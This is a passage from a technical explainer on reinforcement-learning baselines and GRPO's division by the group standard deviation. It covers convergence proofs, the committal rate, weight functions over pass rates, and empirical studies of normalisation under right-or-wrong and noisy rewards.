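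Chung and colleagues also proved that natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline if it samples actions from a separate distribution that keeps every action's probability above a minimum, and reweights the updates to correct for the difference. The minimum can fall over time, as long as it falls more slowly than 1/√t. This is practical for a handful of actions but not for a language model, which has too many possible answers to keep them all above the minimum.

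### The committal rate

The halving example shows that a policy can get stuck if it becomes certain too fast. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) measures this speed with the *committal rate*, a quantity from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Suppose the policy samples the same action a at every step. The committal rate κ is the largest power for which the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of steps.

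The critical value is 1. Suppose the probability of trying something else falls from 1/10 to 1/11 to 1/12 and so on. By the time it reaches 1/N, the chance that the policy has never tried anything else is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … × (N−1)/N, which equals 9/N. This is 10% when N is 90 and 1% when N is 900. It keeps falling towards zero, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If the probability falls faster, for example in proportion to 1/t^1.1, there is a positive chance that the policy never will.

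With positive rewards and no baseline, natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate. Each time the same action is sampled, its logit rises by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of all other actions falls exponentially. Subtracting the policy's true mean reward, often called the *value baseline*, reduces the rate to 1. As an action's probability approaches 1, the policy's mean reward approaches that action's reward, and the advantage shrinks towards zero. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the improvement.

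Mei, Chung and colleagues then proved that natural policy gradient with the value baseline converges to the best action with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Their main theorem covers a softmax policy with bounded, possibly noisy rewards. It assumes that the learner knows the policy's true mean reward, r̄, which a real training run has to estimate. The step size must also be proportional to π(a) × |r(a) − r̄|, where r(a) is the sampled action's true mean reward, which a learner would not know either. The factor π(a) in the step size cancels the division by π(a) that makes the natural gradient so aggressive.

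Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, with noise of ±3 on the best action's reward. The second-best action started with a probability of 0.88, and the policy stayed with it for about 8 million updates before moving to the best action.

### How long the ordinary gradient takes

Later, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that the ordinary gradient converges to the best action with a constant step size, though the step size had to be small. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to any constant step size, provided that rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same mean reward.

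The factor 1 − π(a) makes this possible. Even if the policy samples one action repeatedly, the probability of the others falls no faster than 1/t, so it eventually samples another. The proof is for an algorithm without a baseline, but the result also holds for any constant baseline, because subtracting a constant keeps the rewards bounded and creates no ties. A low constant baseline therefore cannot trap the ordinary gradient forever, at least in a bandit with a separate logit for each action.

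It can still take longer than any real training run. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studied the reward lost over a fixed number of rounds, compared with always choosing the best action. With two actions, a step size slightly below the difference in their mean rewards, Δ, is enough to keep this loss small. With more actions, the step size may need to be as small as Δ², up to constant factors.

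The hard case has two good actions whose mean rewards differ only by Δ, and many much worse actions. As the bad actions lose probability, the logits of both good actions rise. Whichever good action is ahead gets sampled more often, so its logit rises faster and a random lead grows. By the time the bad actions have negligible probability, one good action has almost all of it, and if the step size is too large, which one is close to random. If it is the second-best action, the policy may stay with it for the rest of the run. For rewards with means between 0 and 1 and noise of up to about 1, avoiding this when Δ is 0.01 could take a step size on the order of 0.0001.

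The analysis treats training as a continuous random process, an approximation that Lattimore believes is accurate but does not prove. The hard case requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and simulations with three actions did not show the same failure. A follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves a similar guarantee for ordinary discrete updates. The guarantee requires a step size of about Δ² divided by the product of the largest difference in mean reward and the logarithm of the number of rounds, a requirement Lattimore calls disappointing.

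These limits matter most when two good behaviours have nearly equal rewards. If C's reward is ten times B's, the two are easy to tell apart once both have appeared, and the main difficulty is producing C at all.

### The group mean and the second-best answer

In the earlier group of fourteen As, one B and one C, the mean reward of 2.25 lies between B's reward and C's. It therefore acts as a gap baseline, and only C gets a positive advantage. B's advantage is −0.25, even though its reward is twice that of the routine answer.

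B's penalty depends on the other answers in its group. With fifteen As and one B, the mean is 1.06 and B's advantage is +0.94. A sampled B shares its group with at least one C about 14% of the time. Over all groups, B's average advantage is still positive, about 0.68. In the group with one C, the mean exceeds B's reward only because C's reward is above 16.

The penalty on B is also smaller than it looks. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so each behaviour's logit changes by the sum of its own advantages divided by 16, times the step size. The table uses a large step size, 1, to make the effect easy to see.

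| Behaviour | Advantage of each rollout | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.25 | −1.094 | 90% | 71.7% |
| B | −0.25 | −0.016 | 9% | 21.1% |
| C | +17.75 | +1.109 | 1% | 7.2% |

B's probability more than doubles despite its negative advantage, because A's logit falls much further. In a softmax bandit, a behaviour loses probability only if its logit falls relative to a weighted average of all the logits.

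As training continues and B becomes the common answer, this protection disappears. In a group of fifteen Bs and one C, the mean is 3.125 and each B has an advantage of −1.125, so the update moves probability from B to C. This is correct if C's reward is accurate, but if the grader scored C too high by mistake, the update moves the policy away from B, its best real answer.

In a language model, answers share parameters and often share their opening words, so a negative advantage for B also lowers the probability of answers that begin the same way, including better ones the model has not yet produced.

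### A separate baseline for each action

Turner and Einhorn made a similar criticism in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They consider a model that completes "We had a…" with "wedding" (reward 1) or "party" (reward 0.5), which start out equally likely. The baseline is a learned prediction of the reward. It starts at 0 and, after each attempt, becomes the reward just received. The update adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word.

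| Attempt | Word | Baseline | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

Every "party" lowers the baseline, so the reward for the next "wedding" is above the baseline again. The logit of "wedding" grows without limit, although its reward never changes. Turner and Einhorn object that one kind of event should provide only a finite amount of reinforcement.

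They also argue that the update penalises exploration. Suppose "We had a party at Chuck E. Cheese" would get a reward of 2, but the model has never written it. Each ordinary sentence containing "party" scores below the baseline, so the update makes the word less likely, and the model becomes even less likely to write the better sentence.

Changing to another action-independent baseline would not fix this on average. The expected update favours "party" over "wedding" only if sentences that begin with "party" earn more than 1 on average, which requires the Chuck E. Cheese ending to follow "party" more than a third of the time. Below that share, the expected update moves away from "party".

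Their proposal, *action-conditioned TD error* (ACTDE), uses a separate baseline for each action, equal to the reward the model predicts for that action. Once the model has learned that "wedding" earns 1, another "wedding" has an advantage of zero. In the example, the first "wedding" raises its logit by 1, the first "party" raises its logit by 0.5, and training stops with the probability of "wedding" at just over 60%. Each action's final logit is its initial logit plus its reward.

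This baseline depends on the sampled action, so the proof at the start of this section does not apply to it. When its predictions are accurate, it cancels the whole expected gradient, and the policy stops changing before it reaches the highest expected reward. The stopping point depends on the scale of the rewards. In the A/B/C example, this rule would give C nearly all the probability with the original rewards, but only about 6% if every reward were divided by ten. The final policy maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, so in this simple setting ACTDE optimises an objective already in common use.

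Einhorn tested ACTDE on a small transformer that played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. ACTDE did not settle on a single strategy, but its results varied between trials, and over 10,000 epochs it drifted slowly towards less decisive play. Turner and Einhorn suspected it was moving towards equal probabilities, which would mean losing most of what it had learned from the rewards. A planned comparison on text adventures produced no result because the language models could not learn to play.

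Several replies to the essay questioned its diagnosis. One commenter blamed the learning rate of the value estimate, which makes the baseline jump to the latest reward, and said the advantage itself is correct. The arithmetic supports the commenter's explanation of the oscillation, but it also supports Turner and Einhorn's broader point that policy gradients keep reinforcing an event whose reward the model can already predict. With the exact mean reward as the baseline, "wedding" at 88% still has an advantage of 0.06, and its advantage stays positive until its probability reaches 1, so its logit grows without limit even if the baseline never oscillates.

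Another reply was that the real problem is too little exploration. Reinforcement learning already has remedies for this, such as entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for keeping its behaviour varied. Others pointed out that complete collapse is sometimes desirable, since a model choosing between saving a life and committing murder should not give murder a probability in proportion to its reward. Turner replied that he sees reward as shaping how a model makes decisions, and that a model can learn to reason correctly without unlimited reinforcement.

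Another comment compared the proposal with Q-Prop, an earlier method with an action-dependent baseline. Q-Prop added a correction term to keep the average update unchanged, because its purpose was only to reduce noise. According to the commenter, a later paper, *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines*, found that the noise reduction was negligible and that Q-Prop's benefit came from a bug in which the code normalised the advantages without applying the same scaling to the correction term.

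## Dividing by the standard deviation

After subtracting the group mean, GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This puts the rewards for every prompt on the same scale, so the same learning rate can work for a prompt with rewards from 0 to 1 and one with rewards from 0 to 100. It also limits how much one rollout can influence the update, however high its reward.

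### The largest possible advantage

Let d be one rollout's reward minus the group mean. Centred rewards add up to zero, so those of the other G − 1 rollouts add up to −d. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all of them are equal, at −d/(G − 1) each, and that sum is d²/(G − 1). The variance is the sum of all G squares divided by G, so

variance ≥ (d² + d²/(G − 1))/G = d²/(G − 1)

The standard deviation is therefore at least |d|/√(G − 1), and dividing d by it gives

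|advantage| ≤ √(G − 1)

The limit is 1 for a group of 2, 3.873 for a group of 16 and 7.94 for a group of 64. Code that divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G has a slightly lower limit, 3.75 for a group of 16.

A rollout reaches the limit whenever all the others in its group get the same reward and it beats them by any amount. The table uses the running example, in which A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 20.

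| Group of 16 | Best rollout's reward minus mean | Best rollout's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen A, one B | 0.94 | 3.873 |
| Fourteen A, one B, one C | 17.75 | 3.868 |
| Fifteen A, one answer with a reward of 1 million | 937,499 | 3.873 |

B gets a slightly larger advantage for scoring 1 point more than A than C gets for scoring 19 points more than A, because C's group also contains a B.

Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the proportions between centred rewards within a group but removes differences in scale between groups. In the group with one C, the centred rewards of C, B and A are 17.75, −0.25 and −1.25, and dividing by the standard deviation of 4.59 turns them into 3.868, −0.054 and −0.272. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantages stay the same if every reward in the group rises by the same constant or is multiplied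 by the same positive factor. In a group of two, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between their rewards.

Small differences in reward therefore count as much as large ones. If fifteen answers score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the higher-scoring answer also gets an advantage of 3.873, provided that the constant in the denominator is much smaller than the standard deviation.

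The loss of magnitude can reverse the order in which the policy learns B and C. These are the expected pushes on their logits when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01:

| Advantage | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the policy's mean | +0.065 | +0.187 |
| Normalised, groups of 2 | +0.080 | +0.010 |
| Normalised, groups of 16 | +0.204 | +0.037 |
| Normalised, extremely large groups | +0.034 | +0.098 |

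With groups of 16, training reinforces B about 5.5 times as strongly as C. Most Bs appear in groups without a C, where the rewards barely differ. A group with one B has a standard deviation of 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies B's advantage by about four. A group with one C has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so C's advantage shrinks by that factor. Raising C's reward would not help, because a lone C's normalised advantage is already almost at its maximum.

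Extremely large groups restore the original order. They all have nearly the same standard deviation, 1.90 in this example, so the division scales every push equally. The reversal comes from estimating the standard deviation separately in each small group. Vojnovic and Yun derive the general result that, in the limit of large groups, GRPO maximises expected reward divided by the reward's standard deviation under the previous policy.

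Unlike clipping rewards at 2, normalisation gives C a higher advantage than B when they share a group. Once B is the common answer, a group of fifteen Bs and one C gives C an advantage of 3.873 and each B an advantage of −0.258. The policy can therefore learn C late in training if it still samples C.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many training runs on mathematics and programming give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the G rollouts succeed, the mean reward is q = k/G and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), or √(k(G − k))/G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* writes it. The advantages follow directly:

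success: √((1 − q)/q)

failure: −√(q/(1 − q))

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, derive the same pair of formulas. In a group of 16, they give:

| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.873 | −0.258 |
| 4 | +1.732 | −0.577 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 12 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| 15 | +0.258 | −3.873 |

To see what this does on average, take a group so large that q equals the prompt's true pass rate, p. The gradient of p, written ∇p, is the sum of the gradients of the probabilities of all correct answers. The average update weights those gradients by the advantage of a success, so correct answers contribute √((1 − p)/p) × ∇p. All probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for wrong answers add up to −∇p. Their advantage is negative too, so they contribute √(p/(1 − p)) × ∇p. The total is

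average update = (√((1 − p)/p) + √(p/(1 − p))) × ∇p = ∇p/√(p(1 − p))

The factor in front of ∇p is the method's *weight function*, w(p). With a weight of 1, training maximises the average pass rate over all prompts. GRPO's idealised weight function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

Multiplying ∇p by w(p) gives the gradient of some function of p, namely the one whose derivative is w(p). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that for GRPO this function is

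h(p) = 2 arcsin(√p)

On this scale, raising a prompt's pass rate from 0 to 1% is worth 0.20, and raising it from 50% to 51% is worth 0.02. The last step from 99% to 100% is worth 0.20 again. Davis and Recht found that several other methods also maximise an increasing function of the pass rate and differ only in which one:

| Method | Objective h(p) | Weight at 1% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
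|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 2 arcsin(√p) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Training only on correct samples | close to log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Dividing by the variance | close to log(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

The size of a prompt's update depends on both its weight and ∇p, which varies with the pass rate, so ten times the weight does not by itself mean ten times the update. If a single logit controls the pass rate of a softmax policy, ∇p equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate but only 0.0099 at 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the update for the 1% prompt from about one twenty-fifth to about one-fifth of the update for the 50% prompt, but prompts near 50% still get the largest updates.

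### What small groups do to the weight

The idealised weight grows as success becomes rarer, reaching about 32 at a pass rate of 0.1%. A real group cannot produce a weight this large, because no advantage in a group of size G can exceed √(G − 1).

Davis and Recht give an exact formula for groups of any size. Pick one rollout and let s be the number of successes among the other G − 1. Write b_s for the advantage the rollout gets if it succeeds and a_s for the advantage it gets if it fails. If the constant in the denominator is negligible,

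b_s = √((G − 1 − s)/(s + 1)) and a_s = −√(s/(G − s))

For a given s, the average update is (b_s − a_s) × ∇p. Averaging over s gives the weight:

w(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) × C(G − 1, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(G − 1 − s)

where s runs from 0 to G − 1 and C(G − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s successes from G − 1 rollouts.

At a pass rate of 1% in a group of 16, there is an 86% chance that none of the other 15 rollouts succeeds, in which case b_s − a_s is 3.873. There is a 13% chance that exactly one does, which gives 2.904. Including the small contributions from larger values of s, the average is about 3.7, a little more than a third of the idealised value of 10.

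| Pass rate | Idealised weight | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The weight levels off at √(G − 1) as the pass rate approaches zero. For a group of 16, a prompt with a 0.1% pass rate therefore gets almost the same weight as one with a 1% pass rate, even though its successes are ten times rarer. With groups of two or three, the weight does not depend on the pass rate at all, because every group with both successes and failures has the same standard deviation. GRPO then maximises the plain pass rate, with a constant weight of 1 for groups of two and 1.41 for groups of three.

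As the constant in the denominator (ε in Davis and Recht) grows, differences in standard deviation between groups matter less, and the objective again approaches the plain pass rate.

### Rare failures

The weight function is symmetric, so a prompt with a 99% success rate gets the same weight as one with a 1% success rate. Successes on the 99% prompt get an advantage close to zero. A failure in a group with fifteen successes gets an advantage of −3.873.

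Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, observed this when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on competition-style mathematics problems. As accuracy rose, most rollouts had small positive or zero advantages, and the increasingly rare failures had large negative ones.

Whether this weighting is useful depends on the goal. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures tenfold, which matters if the system must be reliable. If the goal is for the model to discover rare solutions, the same weight on an almost solved prompt is misplaced. The weighting also amplifies the effect of grading mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer on a prompt that the model otherwise always solves, that answer gets the strongest penalty the method can give.

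### When every reward is equal

A *zero-variance group*, in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, still leaves the policy unchanged, apart from the effect of any KL penalty. Subtracting the mean makes every advantage in the group zero before any division.

A group of G responses to a prompt with pass rate p has zero reward variance with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of 16, this is 85% at a pass rate of either 1% or 99%, but only about 0.003% at 50%. The normalisation therefore gives its largest weights to the prompts that most often produce no update.

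As models improve, more of their training problems become too easy to produce mixed groups. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two models only on mathematics problems that each model had solved in all eight initial attempts. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one with 4 billion. Some learning was possible because a model can solve a problem eight times in a row even if its true pass rate is below 100%. A problem with a true pass rate of 90% has a 43% chance of being selected this way, and later groups of attempts at it can still contain failures.

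Yang and colleagues then compared several ways to restore a learning signal. Two of them show what a group needs:

| Training on saturated problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two imaginary zero rewards in the group statistics | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards in the group statistics | 30.70 | 35.87 |
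| Two deliberately wrong solutions in each group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The imaginary zeros lower the mean and create some variance, so each of the eight correct rollouts gets an advantage of 0.50 or 0.61. The other method replaces two correct rollouts with wrong solutions, which the model writes when instructed to answer incorrectly. The remaining six correct rollouts each get an advantage of 0.58, about the same as with imaginary zeros. The wrong solutions get −1.73 each, so only this method also trains the model away from wrong solutions.

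Adding imaginary zero rewards helped the smaller model, but the larger model did worse than with standard GRPO. The zeros act like a low baseline, which reinforces whatever the policy samples. Nonzero advantages carry no new information unless the rollouts differ in quality.

### Does the choice of function matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. With a single question, maximising p, log p or 2 arcsin(√p) has the same solution, because all three increase with p. With many questions, a sufficiently expressive model can put all its probability on correct answers to every question, which is optimal under any increasing function of the pass rate. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is best for every task.

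The argument applies only to the end of training in a model with no limits. Davis and Recht acknowledge that the function may affect how training proceeds, and that its practical effect is hard to predict when there are many questions. These exceptions are the starting point for arguing that the weights matter.

If training stops early, the choice of objective can affect whether a hard prompt is solved. Suppose that a single logit controls each prompt's pass rate and that training follows the exact gradient. If the objective is the plain pass rate, a prompt that starts at 1% takes 8.1 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. The ratio is only 3.7 under the arcsine objective, and about 5.7 with groups of 16.

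Prompts can also compete for a model's limited capacity. Suppose that a model can make only one of two improvements:

| Objective | Moderate prompt, 50% to 60% | Hard prompt, 1% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Arcsine, idealised | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GRPO with groups of 16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Replacing the plain pass rate with the arcsine objective changes which prompt is favoured, from the moderate one to the hard one. With groups of 16, the weight on the hard prompt is so far below its idealised value that the moderate one is favoured again. Someone who chose GRPO for its emphasis on hard problems could therefore lose that emphasis by using small groups.

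Zhou and colleagues argue that, under a fixed computing budget, uniform sampling and nearly uniform weights waste effort on questions the model has already solved, while the hardest questions rarely produce a success to learn from. Their method gives more weight and more attempts to questions of intermediate difficulty, and they report higher accuracy than existing methods on twelve benchmarks. However, the method also changes how the loss averages over tokens and drops the KL penalty, so the overall gain does not measure the effect of the weights alone.

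*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calls the normalisation step the dial that controls where learning happens and how strongly. The mix of problems in the training set also affects both. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* suggests that removing the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, can make a model more robust to a training set with an uneven mix of difficulties.

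These arguments show that the function matters in a real run, where time and capacity are always limited, but they do not show that the arcsine is the right function. GRPO's inventors did not derive the division from a preference for very hard and very easy prompts, and Davis and Recht could find no such justification for it afterwards.

### Why GRPO raises the pass rate

A KL penalty makes the choice of function matter even in an unlimited model, because the policy has to trade success against distance from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025; ICML 2026) derives the result for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards.

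The analysis treats training as a series of rounds. Each round computes the advantages from the previous policy's pass rate, then finds the policy that maximises the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. The solution multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by one common factor and that of every wrong answer by a smaller one. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore change as follows:

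new odds = reference odds × exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε)))

Here p is the pass rate in the previous round and ε is a small constant. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the new pass rate is higher than the reference model's. If the pass rate settles over successive rounds, its final value is also higher than the reference model's. The paper calls this *success amplification*.

Mean-centring alone is enough to guarantee the improvement, since the same calculation then multiplies the reference odds by exp(1/β), which is also greater than 1. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. It has the same effect as multiplying β by √(p(1 − p)), which cuts the penalty to half its nominal strength at a pass rate of 50% and to a tenth at 1%. For a reference pass rate of 1% and β = 0.25, mean-centring alone leads to a pass rate of 36%, while the normalised version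 leads to nearly 100%.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The reference model must sometimes succeed, because a pass rate of zero stays at zero.
- Each round must find the exact optimum among all possible policies, with no limit on what the model can represent.
- The advantages must come from the true pass rate, which a small group can only estimate.
- There is no ratio clipping, and the reference model stays fixed.

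The paper partly relaxes the requirement of an exact optimum. If the rounds converge and the total error from imperfect optimisation stays below some bound, the final pass rate is within twice that bound of the predicted pass rate.

Success amplification does not guarantee that the pass rate rises every round. The convergence proof applies only when the starting pass rate is close enough to a stable one and β is large enough for that stable rate. With β = 5, ε = 0.00001 and a reference pass rate of 0.1%, the formula gives pass rates of 35%, 0.15%, 14% and 0.18% over the first four rounds. When success is rare, its advantage is very large and the policy overshoots. In the next round, success is common and its advantage is small, so the KL penalty pulls the policy almost all the way back to the reference model.

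In the formula, every correct answer keeps its share of the probability of success, so the probability of a rare kind of correct answer grows by the same factor as that of a common one. Simulations by Plyusov and colleagues showed that this does not hold in sampled training, because each group reinforces only the correct answers it contains.

The paper tested the theory by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Consistent with the theory, the pass rate rose quickly to 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on questions that the reference model never solved.

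The improvement was smaller than the formula predicts. The run used β = 0.1, for which the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e^20, or about 500 million, so every question that the reference model solved even once in 50 attempts should have reached a success rate of almost 100%. The paper attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. Those errors dominate in this run, so the theorem predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

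## Whether to normalise, and over which samples

Training code can divide centred rewards by the standard deviation of one group or of a whole batch, or leave them undivided. The best choice depends mostly on the kind of reward. It usually makes little difference when rewards are reliable right-or-wrong judgements, but dividing by the group's standard deviation has produced measurably worse models when scores are noisy or outcomes depend on chance.

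### Reliable right-or-wrong rewards

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's technical report on its reasoning model, compared three versions of GRPO, which divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group, by that of a minibatch, or not at all. The three versions did not differ significantly in test performance or in how quickly answers grew longer during training. Mistral chose the minibatch version because the group version gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

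*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which developed the ScaleRL training recipe, made a similar comparison of three versions that all subtracted the group mean and differed only in the denominator. ScaleRL divides by the batch's standard deviation, which the paper calls theoretically sound and "marginally better". *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that dividing by the group's standard deviation neither helped nor harmed training on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

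Group size helps explain why these differences are so small. GRPO's idealised weight function is five times higher at a pass rate of 1% than at 50%, but real groups are too small to produce that ratio. With groups of 8, the weight is 1.9 at a pass rate of 50% and at most 2.6 at any other, so dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts by less than 50%.

If the denominator matters so little, something else must explain GRPO's success. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested GRPO with parts removed, and attributes its success mainly to ignoring prompts on which every answer is wrong. Subtracting the group mean already does this, so a method that skips the division gets the same benefit. RAFT, a much simpler method that trains only on correct answers, came close to GRPO and PPO in performance.

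The ScaleRL study found that excluding groups whose samples all received the same reward, so that they no longer counted towards the average loss, raised the level of performance that training eventually approached.

The clearest exception involves easy data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with 8 answers per prompt and 128 prompts per batch. They used an easy and a hard set of 5,000 problems each. The easy problems came from school mathematics and the lowest level of a standard benchmark, and the hard ones came from a more advanced collection, sampled to favour difficult problems. The researchers subtracted the batch mean, with and without dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

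On the easy set, the model soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards fell sharply. Training was more stable and accuracy was higher without dividing by the standard deviation. On the hard set, rewards stayed varied, and training worked about equally well with or without the division. The results are learning curves on six mathematics benchmarks, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

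Dividing by the batch's standard deviation can make training unstable when nearly all answers are correct. When half the answers in a batch are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a wrong answer gets an advantage of −1. When 98% are correct, the standard deviation is 0.14 and a wrong answer gets −7. The few remaining failures, some of which may be grading errors, then dominate the update.

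This test concerns the batch's standard deviation, so it does not show what GRPO's own denominator, the group's standard deviation, does on easy data. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, the best-known method that doesn't divide by a standard deviation, doesn't settle the question either. As Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's adjustment for answer length, which Dr. GRPO's developers found encourages longer answers. The comparison therefore cannot show which change caused a gain.

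### Graded and noisy rewards

Many tasks have no right answer to check, so a reward model or another language model gives each answer a score. The size of a difference between two scores then carries information, which dividing by the group's standard deviation removes. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, illustrate this with two groups of three answers:

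| Rewards | Standard deviation | Centred rewards | Normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.408 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.041 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

The best answer in the first group beats its group's average by ten times as much as the best answer in the second group does, but both get the same advantage.

The problem is worse if the scores are noisy. Li and colleagues model each reward as the answer's true quality plus random error. Normalisation gives every group the same total variance, however much of it is error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 on one prompt, error makes up 1.5% of the variance in its rewards. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.02 on another, error makes up 86%. Normalisation makes the advantages equally large on both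 prompts, whereas with mean-centring only, the typical advantage is 7.5 times smaller on the second prompt than on the first.

Weng and colleagues measured how noisy such scores can be by having language models score the same answers ten times, using 100 prompts with 16 answers each. An answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding code that checked explicit requirements, such as a word limit, reduced this to 11.8%. Dividing an advantage by a standard deviation preserves its sign but can turn a tiny advantage with the wrong sign into a large one.

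Li and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 prompts from real conversations, 8 answers per prompt and a reward model that scored quality. They trained with three rewards. One was quality alone, and the other two multiplied quality by a measure of how much an answer differed from the others in its group. The first measure counted four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. The second used a classifier to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. The table gives each result with the division first, then without it.

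| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The exception was creative writing, which fell by 0.9 points, well within that benchmark's reported uncertainty of three to four points. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the comparisons behind both win rates, so they reflect its preferences as well as quality.

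Weng and colleagues ran a similar check with a 7-billion-parameter model and rewards between 0 and 1. The two versions improved at the same rate early on, but later the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on a test of instruction following. Weng and colleagues describe this as a diagnostic experiment, with a different scoring model from their main runs.

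The version without the division also multiplied every advantage by 6. The best answer in the group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then gets an advantage of 3 instead of 1.22, and the best answer in the close group gets 0.3. The optimiser, Adam, largely cancels any constant factor on the whole gradient, but the multiplier also increases the weight of the rewards relative to the KL penalty. The comparison therefore does not completely isolate the effect of the denominator.

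The same concern has influenced larger training runs. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trains models of up to 397 billion parameters to operate computers, with 16 rollouts per task and rewards from 0 to 1 for partial progress. It turns off the division because it amplifies noise when all rollouts do about equally well, but does not report a run with the division for comparison.

Removing the division leaves a different problem on prompts where rewards barely vary. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted the training prompts for multi-turn agents by the variance of their rewards. The gradient from the rewards grew with that variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus stayed the same. Those two terms therefore dominated the update on prompts with little variance, and the agents drifted towards reasoning that sounded varied but ignored the details of the prompt.

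Wang, Gui and their co-workers show that, with mean-centring only, a prompt's reward gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this limit, so noise can dominate where the KL penalty otherwise would. They instead drop low-variance prompts before each update, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution.

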